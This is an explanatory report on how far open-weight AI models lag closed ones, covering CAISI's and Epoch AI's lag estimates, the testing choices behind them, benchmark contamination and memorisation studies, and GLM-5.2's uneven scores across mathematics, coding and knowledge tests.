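Epoch AI used resampling to decide whether a closed model was "significantly better" than an open one. It drew a random sample of its benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others left out, and refitted the whole index. It repeated this many times and compared the two models within each refit, so that an unusual sample affected both. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up.

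On 24 April the best open model in Epoch AI's table was Kimi K2.6, with 151.60 points. The overall record had last been below that on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.45. A rule that requires a higher score therefore gives a lag of 158 days. The record then rose to 154.19 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December and stayed there until 5 February. A more lenient rule, which requires the open model to win in only one refit in twenty, would start the count on 4 February if Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro that often, giving a lag of 79 days. Kimi K2.6 was 2.6 points behind on the best estimate, but the two models' ranges mostly overlap.

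Epoch AI reports that its average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. Both rules are valid. The 5% rule finds the shortest lag that the data can't exclude, while the stricter rule is a more natural measure of when open models drew level. But under the 5% rule, a model with a less certain score more easily counts as having caught a stronger one, so sparse testing makes the lag look shorter.

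The date when open-weight models matched GPT-5 depends heavily on the rule used. GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score of 150 by 0.06 points on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, after 256 days, which is almost the same as CAISI's 260 days from GPT-5 to V4 Pro. Under the 5% rule, however, Kimi K2.5 had probably matched GPT-5 in January, after 173 days, because it was less than two points behind and its range extended well above GPT-5's score.

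CAISI and Epoch AI roughly agree on when open models reached GPT-5's level, but they differ on how far past it the best open models had got. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, and its release-day lag was about five months. In CAISI's fit, V4 Pro was only level with GPT-5. The two organisations scored different models on different tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that the ECI combines around 40 benchmarks, which makes it less dependent on any three of them than CAISI's fit is.

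### Choices made before the lag is counted

Even on a single test, V4 Pro's score depended on how the tester ran it.

| Choice | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | DeepSeek ran V4 Pro at "High" and at "Max" effort | Apex: 27.4% at High, 38.3% at Max; SimpleQA-Verified: 46.2% and 57.9% |
| Prompt | CAISI used a prompt recommended by the developer of GLM-5.2 for mathematics | Scores were 5–10% lower without it |
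| Tools and token budget | DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps on SWE-bench Verified; CAISI set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens | V4 Pro: 80.6% for DeepSeek, 74% for CAISI |
| Version of the test | DeepSeek ran the original Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a verified subset | 67.9% and about 72% |
| Serving | CAISI ran the downloaded weights on rented graphics chips | GPQA Diamond: 90%, the same as DeepSeek's figure |
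| Safeguards | In July, CAISI reported tests of closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off | Fewer refusals on cybersecurity tasks |
| Weights in the index | Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.0 to 4.1 | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 by 8 points, then by 11 |

Reasoning effort greatly affects V4 Pro's performance, but it can't explain why the lag estimates differ, because DeepSeek, CAISI and Artificial Analysis all used the Max setting for their main results. Differences in how the model was served can't explain it either, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out errors in its own installation.

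Different prompts could explain a small part of the gap between estimates. DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof of the answer, to make the model reason for longer. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings. V4 Pro scored at least 96% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, so a better prompt could hardly have raised those scores.

Differences in tools and token budgets matter more. DeepSeek reported nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified for V4 Pro (80.6%) and Opus 4.6 (80.8%). In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower than that and V4 Pro almost seven points lower. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, tools and token budget. V4 Pro may have lost more because it writes a lot before it finishes, so a fixed budget may stop it partway through a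 job. It used 190 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index in April, among the most of any model the company had tested. DeepSeek's in-house testing program may also suit V4 Pro better than the general-purpose one CAISI used. Either way, V4 Pro's extra loss of about five points on one benchmark is small beside the gaps of 14 to 17 points between it and Opus 4.6 on the three decisive tests.

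The public versions of closed models have extra filters that block some requests, particularly about hacking. CAISI reported in July that it had tested GPT-5.5 with such filters off, to measure the most the model could do. The July scores for GPT-5.5 match the ones from May after rounding, so the May scores probably came from the same runs. GPT-5.5's 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is therefore a fair measure of what OpenAI had built, but it may overstate what the public could do with the model.

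DeepSeek's comparison left out some scores for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their developers' services were too busy to answer, and it did not include GPT-5.4 in tests with very long inputs because many requests failed. The Codeforces rating comes from a simulation DeepSeek designed, with 114 problems from 14 past contests. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the simulation submitted ten of them in random order, with a penalty for each failure before the first success.

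### Objections to CAISI's method

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected to CAISI's eight-month estimate, pointing out that three benchmarks produce most of the difference in ability scores. They also noted that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI averaged the ARC-AGI-2 results across tasks, which is not how the ARC Prize Foundation calculates its official scores.

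The arithmetic above supports their main point, and the pattern holds without any one of the three tests. Without PortBench, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 36 points on the other two. Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, the average is 33.5. The incomplete cyber test is probably the weakest evidence of the three. An item response fit estimates a model's ability only from the tasks it attempted, so the estimated 32% is a result of the calculation and doesn't lower V4 Pro's score. But fewer attempts make the result less certain, and the May evaluation doesn't give the number of challenges V4 Pro tried.

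CAISI's statistical model treats each answer as right or wrong, but PortBench gives partial credit, and CAISI didn't explain in its May evaluation how it fitted the partial scores to the model. It promised a fuller account of the method and of PortBench. Until outsiders can inspect the test, they have to trust CAISI that PortBench measures ordinary programming skill.

The weights given to the tests are open to dispute too. If all nine tests counted equally, V4 Pro's average deficit to GPT-5.5 would be 14 points. Counting the five domains equally makes it 20. (The actual fit works with odds, so these averages show only the direction of the effect.) Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one current test each, yet each gets as much weight as the three mathematics tests together. Equal domain weights are common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter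 each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category in its current index. But the choice of domains can shift the lag by months. Giving cybersecurity a fifth of the weight makes more sense for a government worried about cyberattacks than for a company that wants a model for office documents.

CAISI also invites suspicion because it is an American government agency. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance rather than choosing tests for their results. Committing in advance rules out the most obvious way to bias the outcome, but it does not justify the original choice of tests, and the May evaluation includes no dated record of the commitment. The suite has also changed since then. The July results table omits ARC-AGI-2 and includes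 a new cybersecurity test, ExploitBench.

One of CAISI's charts needs careful reading for the same reason. It places the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, on which V4 Pro looks level with American models, beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which it falls behind. CAISI deliberately limited the second group to unfavourable results, but the eight-month estimate comes from the full suite, including the tests on which V4 Pro did well.

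There is little evidence that CAISI skewed its tests against V4 Pro. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which is not a government body, also found open models far behind on its hardest tests. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on difficult, unfamiliar tasks, but it is too long for science questions and contest mathematics.

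Brand and Lambert's last objection is that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standardised set-ups. For programming tasks, the model gets a command line and runs in a loop until it has used up its tokens. Developers train their models to work inside richer programs such as Claude Code, which manage files and long jobs. Brand and Lambert cite the software project Bun, whose code was ported to another programming language with a million changed lines, although benchmarks of this kind suggest that models can't do such work. They want testers to run each model with the program and prompts that suit it best.

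This would raise scores for both open and closed models, and nobody has shown which would gain more. Closed models also perform best in their own developers' programs. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones in real use than Lambert does.

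## What private benchmarks show about contaminated scores

The best open models appear almost twice as far behind closed models on private benchmarks as on public ones. The broadest evidence comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Group | Benchmarks | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Private (8) | FrontierMath and its hardest tier, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, WeirdML, SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations), METR's time horizons, FictionLiveBench (questions about very long stories) | 8 to 10 months |
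| Public (9) | GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems, a mock AIME, GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | 4 to 6 months |

One explanation for the four-month difference is that open models have seen more of the public questions during training. Researchers have found a lot of contamination, but it affects closed models too, so it probably explains only part of the difference.

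### How the study dates a match

The study measures how long open models take to pass each score threshold after closed models do. On GPQA Diamond, for example, closed models passed 70% in September 2024, when OpenAI reported 73.3% for o1-preview, and open models passed it on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1. The study would record a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months, even though R1 scored lower than o1-preview.

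One open release can end several waits for an open model to match a closed model's score, and some of those waits may have been long. A reader asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when closed models had beaten its score more recently than that. The study's team replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but that it had ended a wait of about ten months, which the study had to count. The study's averages are therefore usually longer than the same models' lags on release day, on both public and private tests.

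Benchmarks rarely test every major model, so for each threshold the team asked whether an untested model would probably have crossed it first. They rejected the datapoint when the answer was yes and the lag would have changed much as a result. This removed many crossings and left about 110 datapoints spread over more than three years, so the figures for spring 2026 are based on only a few recent crossings.

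Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made these judgements and wrote nearly all the code. The team published Opus's reasons, checked them by hand and overruled some, each time accepting a datapoint that Opus had rejected. One concern is that Anthropic's models are among those compared. A more ordinary one is that no human or AI can be sure what an untested model would have scored.

### Which way the errors push

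| Source of error | What goes wrong | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | The first model over a threshold is often a lucky one, and testers run more closed models | Too long |
| Missing open models | An untested open model had already crossed the threshold | Too long |
| Missing closed models | An untested closed model had crossed it earlier | Too short |
| Third-party hosting | A faulty installation lowers an open model's score | Too long, mainly on private tests |
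| FrontierMath | OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of its problems | Too long |
| ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Testers send the puzzles to closed models through their developers' own interfaces | Too long |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The open models' scores come from public and self-reported results | Probably too short |

The winner's curse can be large. Suppose five closed models and one open model each average 68%, and chance typically moves a result by two points. Each model has a 16% chance of scoring above 70%, but there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five closed models does. A closed model would then usually cross the threshold first, even though all six are equally good.

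Uneven coverage matters most on the private tests. When the study came out, the ARC Prize Foundation had not published an ARC-AGI-2 score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though CAISI had measured 46%. A reader calculated that an official score near 46% would add lags of about five months behind closed models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind older ones. The study's team agreed but would not use CAISI's figure because CAISI runs the test differently. For example, CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 63%, while its official score was about 69%. The team had expected V4 to shorten the gap more than it had in their results so far.

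To prevent contamination, the people who run WeirdML, METR's tests and FrontierMath keep their questions from the Chinese developers by using outside hosting companies that promise not to store any data. Those companies sometimes set up a model badly. A small loss of quality is hard to spot, even when testers compare several hosts.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and the exposure of the ARC-AGI puzzles could only help closed models. If they raised scores, closed models crossed thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long. Most of the known errors therefore lengthen the private lag, while the one in Humanity's Last Exam probably shortens the public lag. These errors alone may explain some of the four-month difference between the two.

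### Leaked questions and tuned models

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect enormous quantities of web pages and code as training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks built from real software bugs. More than 85% of the projects behind them were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. In more than half of the tasks, the fix was still part of the project's code. For those tasks, a model trained on a recent copy of the project has the answer in its training data.

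Keeping questions secret solves less of this than it seems to. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by what reaches the model:

- **Direct:** the question itself, including a paraphrase or translation. In one experiment they cite, training a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level.
- **Derivative:** the material the question came from, such as the published case reports behind a private medical test.
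- **Temporal:** the later event that settled the answer, such as the discovery of a gene that the model has to predict.
- **Distributional:** the pattern of the questions, which the model has practised so often that it can skip the intended reasoning.
- **Acquired:** an answer that the model finds during the test, for example on the web or in a project's version history.

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct leaks. Whether a model acquires an answer also depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's maker can't guarantee that every later score is clean.

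Distributional leakage is similar to benchmark overfitting, in which a developer tunes a model to the kinds of task in known benchmarks. Overfitting can happen without any leaked questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that developers can raise public scores by building many tasks that closely imitate a benchmark and training on them with reinforcement learning. Choosing among training runs by their benchmark scores has a similar but milder effect, and this may have happened with R1 and AIME.

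Whether open developers do this more than closed ones is a matter of opinion. In the newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, Nathan Lambert presumed that the leading Chinese developers focus "slightly more" on benchmarks because they want to look as if they are always close behind the best closed models. But he called it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to credit their position to overfitting alone. The 17-benchmark study speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, since big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

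Testers have several ways to detect inflated scores, and these don't all find the same thing.

| Check | What the tester does | Finds leaked questions? | Finds overfitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | Compares scores on old contests with scores on contests held after the model was built | Yes | Not if the new contest has the same style |
| Fragments | Shows the model part of a question and lets it continue | Yes, if it memorised the wording | No |
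| Altered questions | Changes names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause | Yes | Partly |
| Rewritten test sets | Renames and rearranges the material around a task without changing the task | Yes | Partly |

Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing how to alter the questions before scoring anything, then publishing the scores on the original and altered questions with their margins of error. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence of contamination but not proof, because altering a question can also make it harder.

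### Completing MATH-500 questions from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers had used for reinforcement learning experiments. They gave the models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they wrote the rest word for word. They compared the results with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 at a similar size.

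| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier US contest) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was only 2%. Mathematical ability alone could not supply the missing text, so memorisation is the only plausible explanation. Qwen3, the next generation, gave similar results.

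The team then tested how this affects reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random half the time, whether or not the answer was right. Its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably, while Llama's hardly changed or fell. To repeat the experiment on uncontaminated questions, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

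The random rewards had mostly taught the model to handle the prompt format, which let it retrieve answers it already had. Part of the apparent gain was recovery, since the standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score. The arithmetic results also suggest that Qwen2.5 was better at mathematics than Llama. Both contamination and real ability therefore contributed to its MATH-500 score, and the score alone cannot separate their effects.

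### Newly set contests

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event, before any developer could train on the questions. They have run more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. For contests with numerical answers, they average each model's score over four attempts at every problem.

One test for contamination compares scores on AIME 2024, whose questions had long been online, with scores on AIME 2025, using human results to correct for any difference in difficulty. If a score of 8 in one year and 9 in the other put a student at the same rank, a model should show about the same difference. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous university-run tournament.

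The worst case was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, whose 2024 score was about 40 points too high. This casts doubt on the 76-day lag between o1-preview and QwQ-32B-Preview, which is based on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The short lag may reflect training on old questions as much as progress in reasoning.

R1's result holds up better. On the new 2025 exam, R1 was still within one problem of o1. New contests can be contaminated too. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, but these were mostly easy and did not change the overall results.

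Contest problems also stay new for only a few months. In the MathArena results, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 89.3% over four contests from the first half of 2025, close to GPT-5's 91.3%. OpenAI released both models after the contests, so these scores do not prove that either could do as well on unseen problems.

### Closed models on SWE-bench Verified

The best evidence about closed models comes from SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a test of a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns per task to try to draw out details of the fix. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new line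 of code and its position in the file.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some of these depended on details missing from the problem description. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which named the missing setting. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged ones out of its headline results, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

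To measure how many points contamination adds, Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that each model had probably seen. They first gave the model the start of a snippet from a project's code and checked whether it continued with a rare name that could not be inferred from the snippet. Then they checked whether the fix was already in the project's code when the model's training data ended. On three open models with known training data, the method correctly ranked a contaminated task against a clean one about nine times in ten.

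Nine of the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard used Claude or GPT-5 models. Without the contaminated tasks, the ten scores fell by 5% to 12% of their original value. One GPT-5 entry went from 359 of 500 tasks (71.8%) to 96 of 149 (64.4%). But the remaining tasks include a larger share of hard ones. If the entry had solved the same share of each difficulty group as on the full benchmark, it would have scored about 68.7% on the remaining tasks. So the harder mix accounts for about three of the seven lost points, and contamination could account for the other four.

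In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks but disguised the projects. Their program reworded the problem description, renamed files and functions consistently, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The team tested each model on three differently disguised versions and averaged the results.

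| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Change in points | Extra steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed, 300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | 116% |

The open model lost the fewest points. It also searched more, taking more than twice as many steps on the disguised projects, which may have limited its loss. The three closed models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their scores, though Gemini's loss is not strictly comparable because it was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

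Disguising a project might simply make its tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise did not make the tasks harder. But this control is weak, because GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 tasks. Losing a quarter of its score, as it did on the old tasks, would have meant solving only four or five fewer, so chance could have hidden a similar drop here.

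### What contamination would have to explain

If leaked questions raised open and closed scores equally, both would cross each threshold earlier and the lag would stay about the same. Only the difference matters. When closed models improve by *g* points a month, leaked questions shorten the measured lag by roughly

(points added to open models − points added to closed models) / *g*.

Leaked questions can hide a lag more easily on tests where scores rise slowly. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 87% on GPQA and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, at 96%, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, leaked questions could hide a four-month lag by raising open models' scores four points more than closed models' scores. On AIME 2024, closed models gained about 35 points in the three months between o1-preview and o1, so hiding a four-month lag at that pace would take a difference of more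 than 40 points.

Contamination could be large enough to explain the whole difference between private and public test scores, but four things would have to be true.

1. **Open models gained more from leaked questions than closed ones.** There is one good reason to expect this: an open model reaches a given score months later, so its developer may have collected training data after more copies of the questions had spread online. QwQ-32B-Preview also fits. The SWE-bench Verified results point the other way, but they include only one open model, and that benchmark is not among the 17.
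2. **Testers treated both kinds of model equally on the private tests.** This is doubtful, given the hosting problems, the thinner coverage of open models and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.
3. **The private and public tests measure similar skills.** They don't. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private, and that category has the longest lag. The study has too little data to tell whether secrecy or subject is responsible.
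4. **Overfitting added nothing.** Nobody has shown this. Tuning a model to imitations of public tests would also widen the difference, without any leaked questions.

A benchmark with a public and a private half avoids the third problem, because both halves test the same skills. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 model set-ups this way. The models ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public half. This is evidence that publishing questions doesn't immediately inflate scores. It provides little evidence about GPQA or MMLU, whose questions had been online for years before the latest models were trained.

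## GLM-5.2 and the uneven catch-up across mathematics, code and knowledge

An open model can match closed ones in one subject and be half a year behind in another. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026, is a well-documented example. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in contest mathematics but trailed it by 36 points on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

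### CAISI's scores

The figures are percentages, and the last column shows how far GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 in points.

| Subject | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 0.9 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
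| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| Software | PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 19.3 |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. To check that this compression did little harm, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai reported on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

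In mathematics, each gap is about half a problem per exam. The gap on GPQA Diamond is 4.1 points, or eight questions out of 198. Chance typically moves the difference between two such scores by about 2.5 points, so this gap could be luck. The FrontierScience gap could even more easily be luck. The PortBench gap is seven times its typical chance variation.

The closed models also differed a lot from each other. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released about five weeks after GPT-5.5, scored 17 points below it on PortBench and 22 below it on CTF-Archive-Diamond. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by only 19 and 9 points on those two tests, so a good part of its gap to GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's lead over every other company selling a model to the public.

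### 187 days overall, 131 in cybersecurity

CAISI fitted two item response models, one to all its benchmarks and one to the cybersecurity tests only, and looked for the older American model closest to GLM-5.2 in each. Overall, the closest was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, 187 days before GLM-5.2. In cybersecurity, it was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, 131 days before GLM-5.2.

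Other estimates of the overall lag are shorter. Using the release-day method, yaroslavvb estimates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which is level with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean almost no lag in coding.

The drop from the 260 days that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May to 187 days for GLM-5.2 does not show that open models gained ten weeks. The two models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took, and GLM-5.2 led by about seven points on the other, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, a model four months newer. Part of the reason may be that the 15 benchmarks in the July fit do not include ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. GLM-5.2 is probably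 weak on that test too, so leaving it out would make the model look closer to the frontier.

### Why contest mathematics comes first

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can mark the answers and decades of old contests supply the questions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding for this reason, and that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) suggests that the recent catch-up may be partly due to popular indices testing skills that are publicly visible and easy to train for. Old contest problems also leak into training data, which inflates some open models' scores more than others'.

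But checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. A program also marks PortBench, by running hidden tests on the code, and GLM-5.2 did badly there. A program can also check answers on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a larger and later open model than GLM-5.2, still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath in July 2026. OpenAI's access to most of the problems may have helped its model, but is unlikely to account for all of the lag. Open developers have therefore caught up in school contests but not in mathematics as a whole.

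This does not show in the contest results because scores are already near the maximum. Suppose a closed model's odds of solving any given task are ten times GLM-5.2's, a gap of 400 points on CAISI's scale, and that all tasks within a test are equally hard.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Odds | Ten times the odds | Score of the stronger model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 70 to 1 | 704 to 1 | 99.9% | 1.3 |
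| PortBench | 41.7% | 0.72 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 | 87.7% | 46.0 |

A huge difference in ability would add only 1.3 points on a 30-problem exam, less than the 3.3 points one problem is worth, so the order of the models near the ceiling is close to random. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ranked first on five of CAISI's nine tests but last of five models on SMT 2025, behind both open models.

Any lag calculated from such scores is equally random. On PUMaC 2024, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5%. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a rounded 95% in May, so the two may have tied, which would make the lag 131 days. If Opus 4.6 fell short by a fraction of a problem, the first public closed model to reach that level in CAISI's published scores was GPT-5.5, and the lag is 54 days. The choice of prompt changed GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%, far more than the gap between these models. A saturated test can show when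 open models reached its ceiling, but by then closed models may have spent months improving in ways the test can't measure.

### Two pictures of programming

Programming shows the widest disagreement between tests. On public ones, GLM-5.2 was at or near the frontier.

- AI Beat (2026) gives it 74.4% on FrontierSWE, a test of long software jobs, against 72.6% for GPT-5.5.
- The same article gives 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, reportedly the first open-weight score above 80%.
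- On Design Arena's coding leaderboard GLM-5.2 took first place, about ten rating points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Kimchi's *GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on one leaderboard* (2026). On a chess-style scale ten points means winning about 51 comparisons in 100.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, calculated lags on 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The lag on the coding index had dropped to a month or two, while the average over all 18 was just under five months. (The title is a joke about extending one trend line to zero.)

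GLM-5.2 did not catch up with closed models on PortBench, where it scored 41.7%. Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's May results, so closed models had been well past that level for at least 131 days when GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 also scored below V4 Pro's 43.8%.

Differences in the testing could explain some of this. CAISI reports each model's best result on PortBench and runs every model in the same simple agent program, with a limit of one million weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, text it reads for the first time counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%, so a wordy model runs out sooner. GLM-5.2 might also have done better in software that its developer had tuned for it. Yet three closed models scored between 61% and 80% under the same limits, and on SWE-bench Verified, with half the token limit, GLM-5.2 scored within six points of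 GPT-5.5.

The more likely explanation is that the public coding tests are familiar to the models. CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated and cites it when disputing Z.ai's comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Kimchi, a company blog with no obvious reason to play down open models, similarly concluded that the gap is within one to three points on individual coding benchmarks but that closed models still lead on private tests and long jobs. Design Arena is a reasonable guide when choosing a model for routine web pages, but PortBench is better for an unfamiliar job of several hours, even though outsiders can't inspect it.

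### Factual recall and the size of the model

People often attribute open models' lag on knowledge tests to size. They argue that a bigger network can store more facts and a richer developer can collect more text to train it on, whereas cheap reinforcement learning improves reasoning without adding facts. If so, open models should take longest to catch up on factual recall.

SimpleQA is the usual test of factual knowledge. The original, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, has 4,326 short questions with one right answer each, and GPT-4o got fewer than 40% of them right. Google later cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answers. About a fifth of the remaining questions ask for a date and another fifth for a person, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

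In January 2025 the evidence seemed to support the size explanation. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 17 points below o1 on the original test. The pattern no longer held by April 2026, when DeepSeek's own comparison on the shorter version of the test put V4 Pro about 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 30 points, a wider gap than the one between V4 Pro and any of the three closed models.

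Those scores may say as much about willingness to guess as about knowledge. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that declines 64% can score at most 36%, however much it knows. Google tries to allow for this by combining two numbers: the share of all questions answered correctly (*c*) and the share of attempted questions answered correctly (*a*). The score is their harmonic mean,

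F = 2ca / (c + a).

A model that attempts half the questions and gets 80% of those right answers 40% of all questions correctly. Its F-score, the harmonic mean of those two percentages, is 53%, the same as that of a model that attempts every question and gets 53% right. Epoch AI reports only the share of all questions answered correctly, so it would score the first model 40% and the second 53%. On 27 August 2026 it discarded its old scores and began telling every model that wrong answers carry no penalty. Refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. DeepSeek published its comparison four months before that change. If Opus 4.6 declined to answer as often as the smaller models in its family, that could account for most of V4 Pro's lead over it.

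What remains of the size explanation can be tested in three ways, though none of them is clean.

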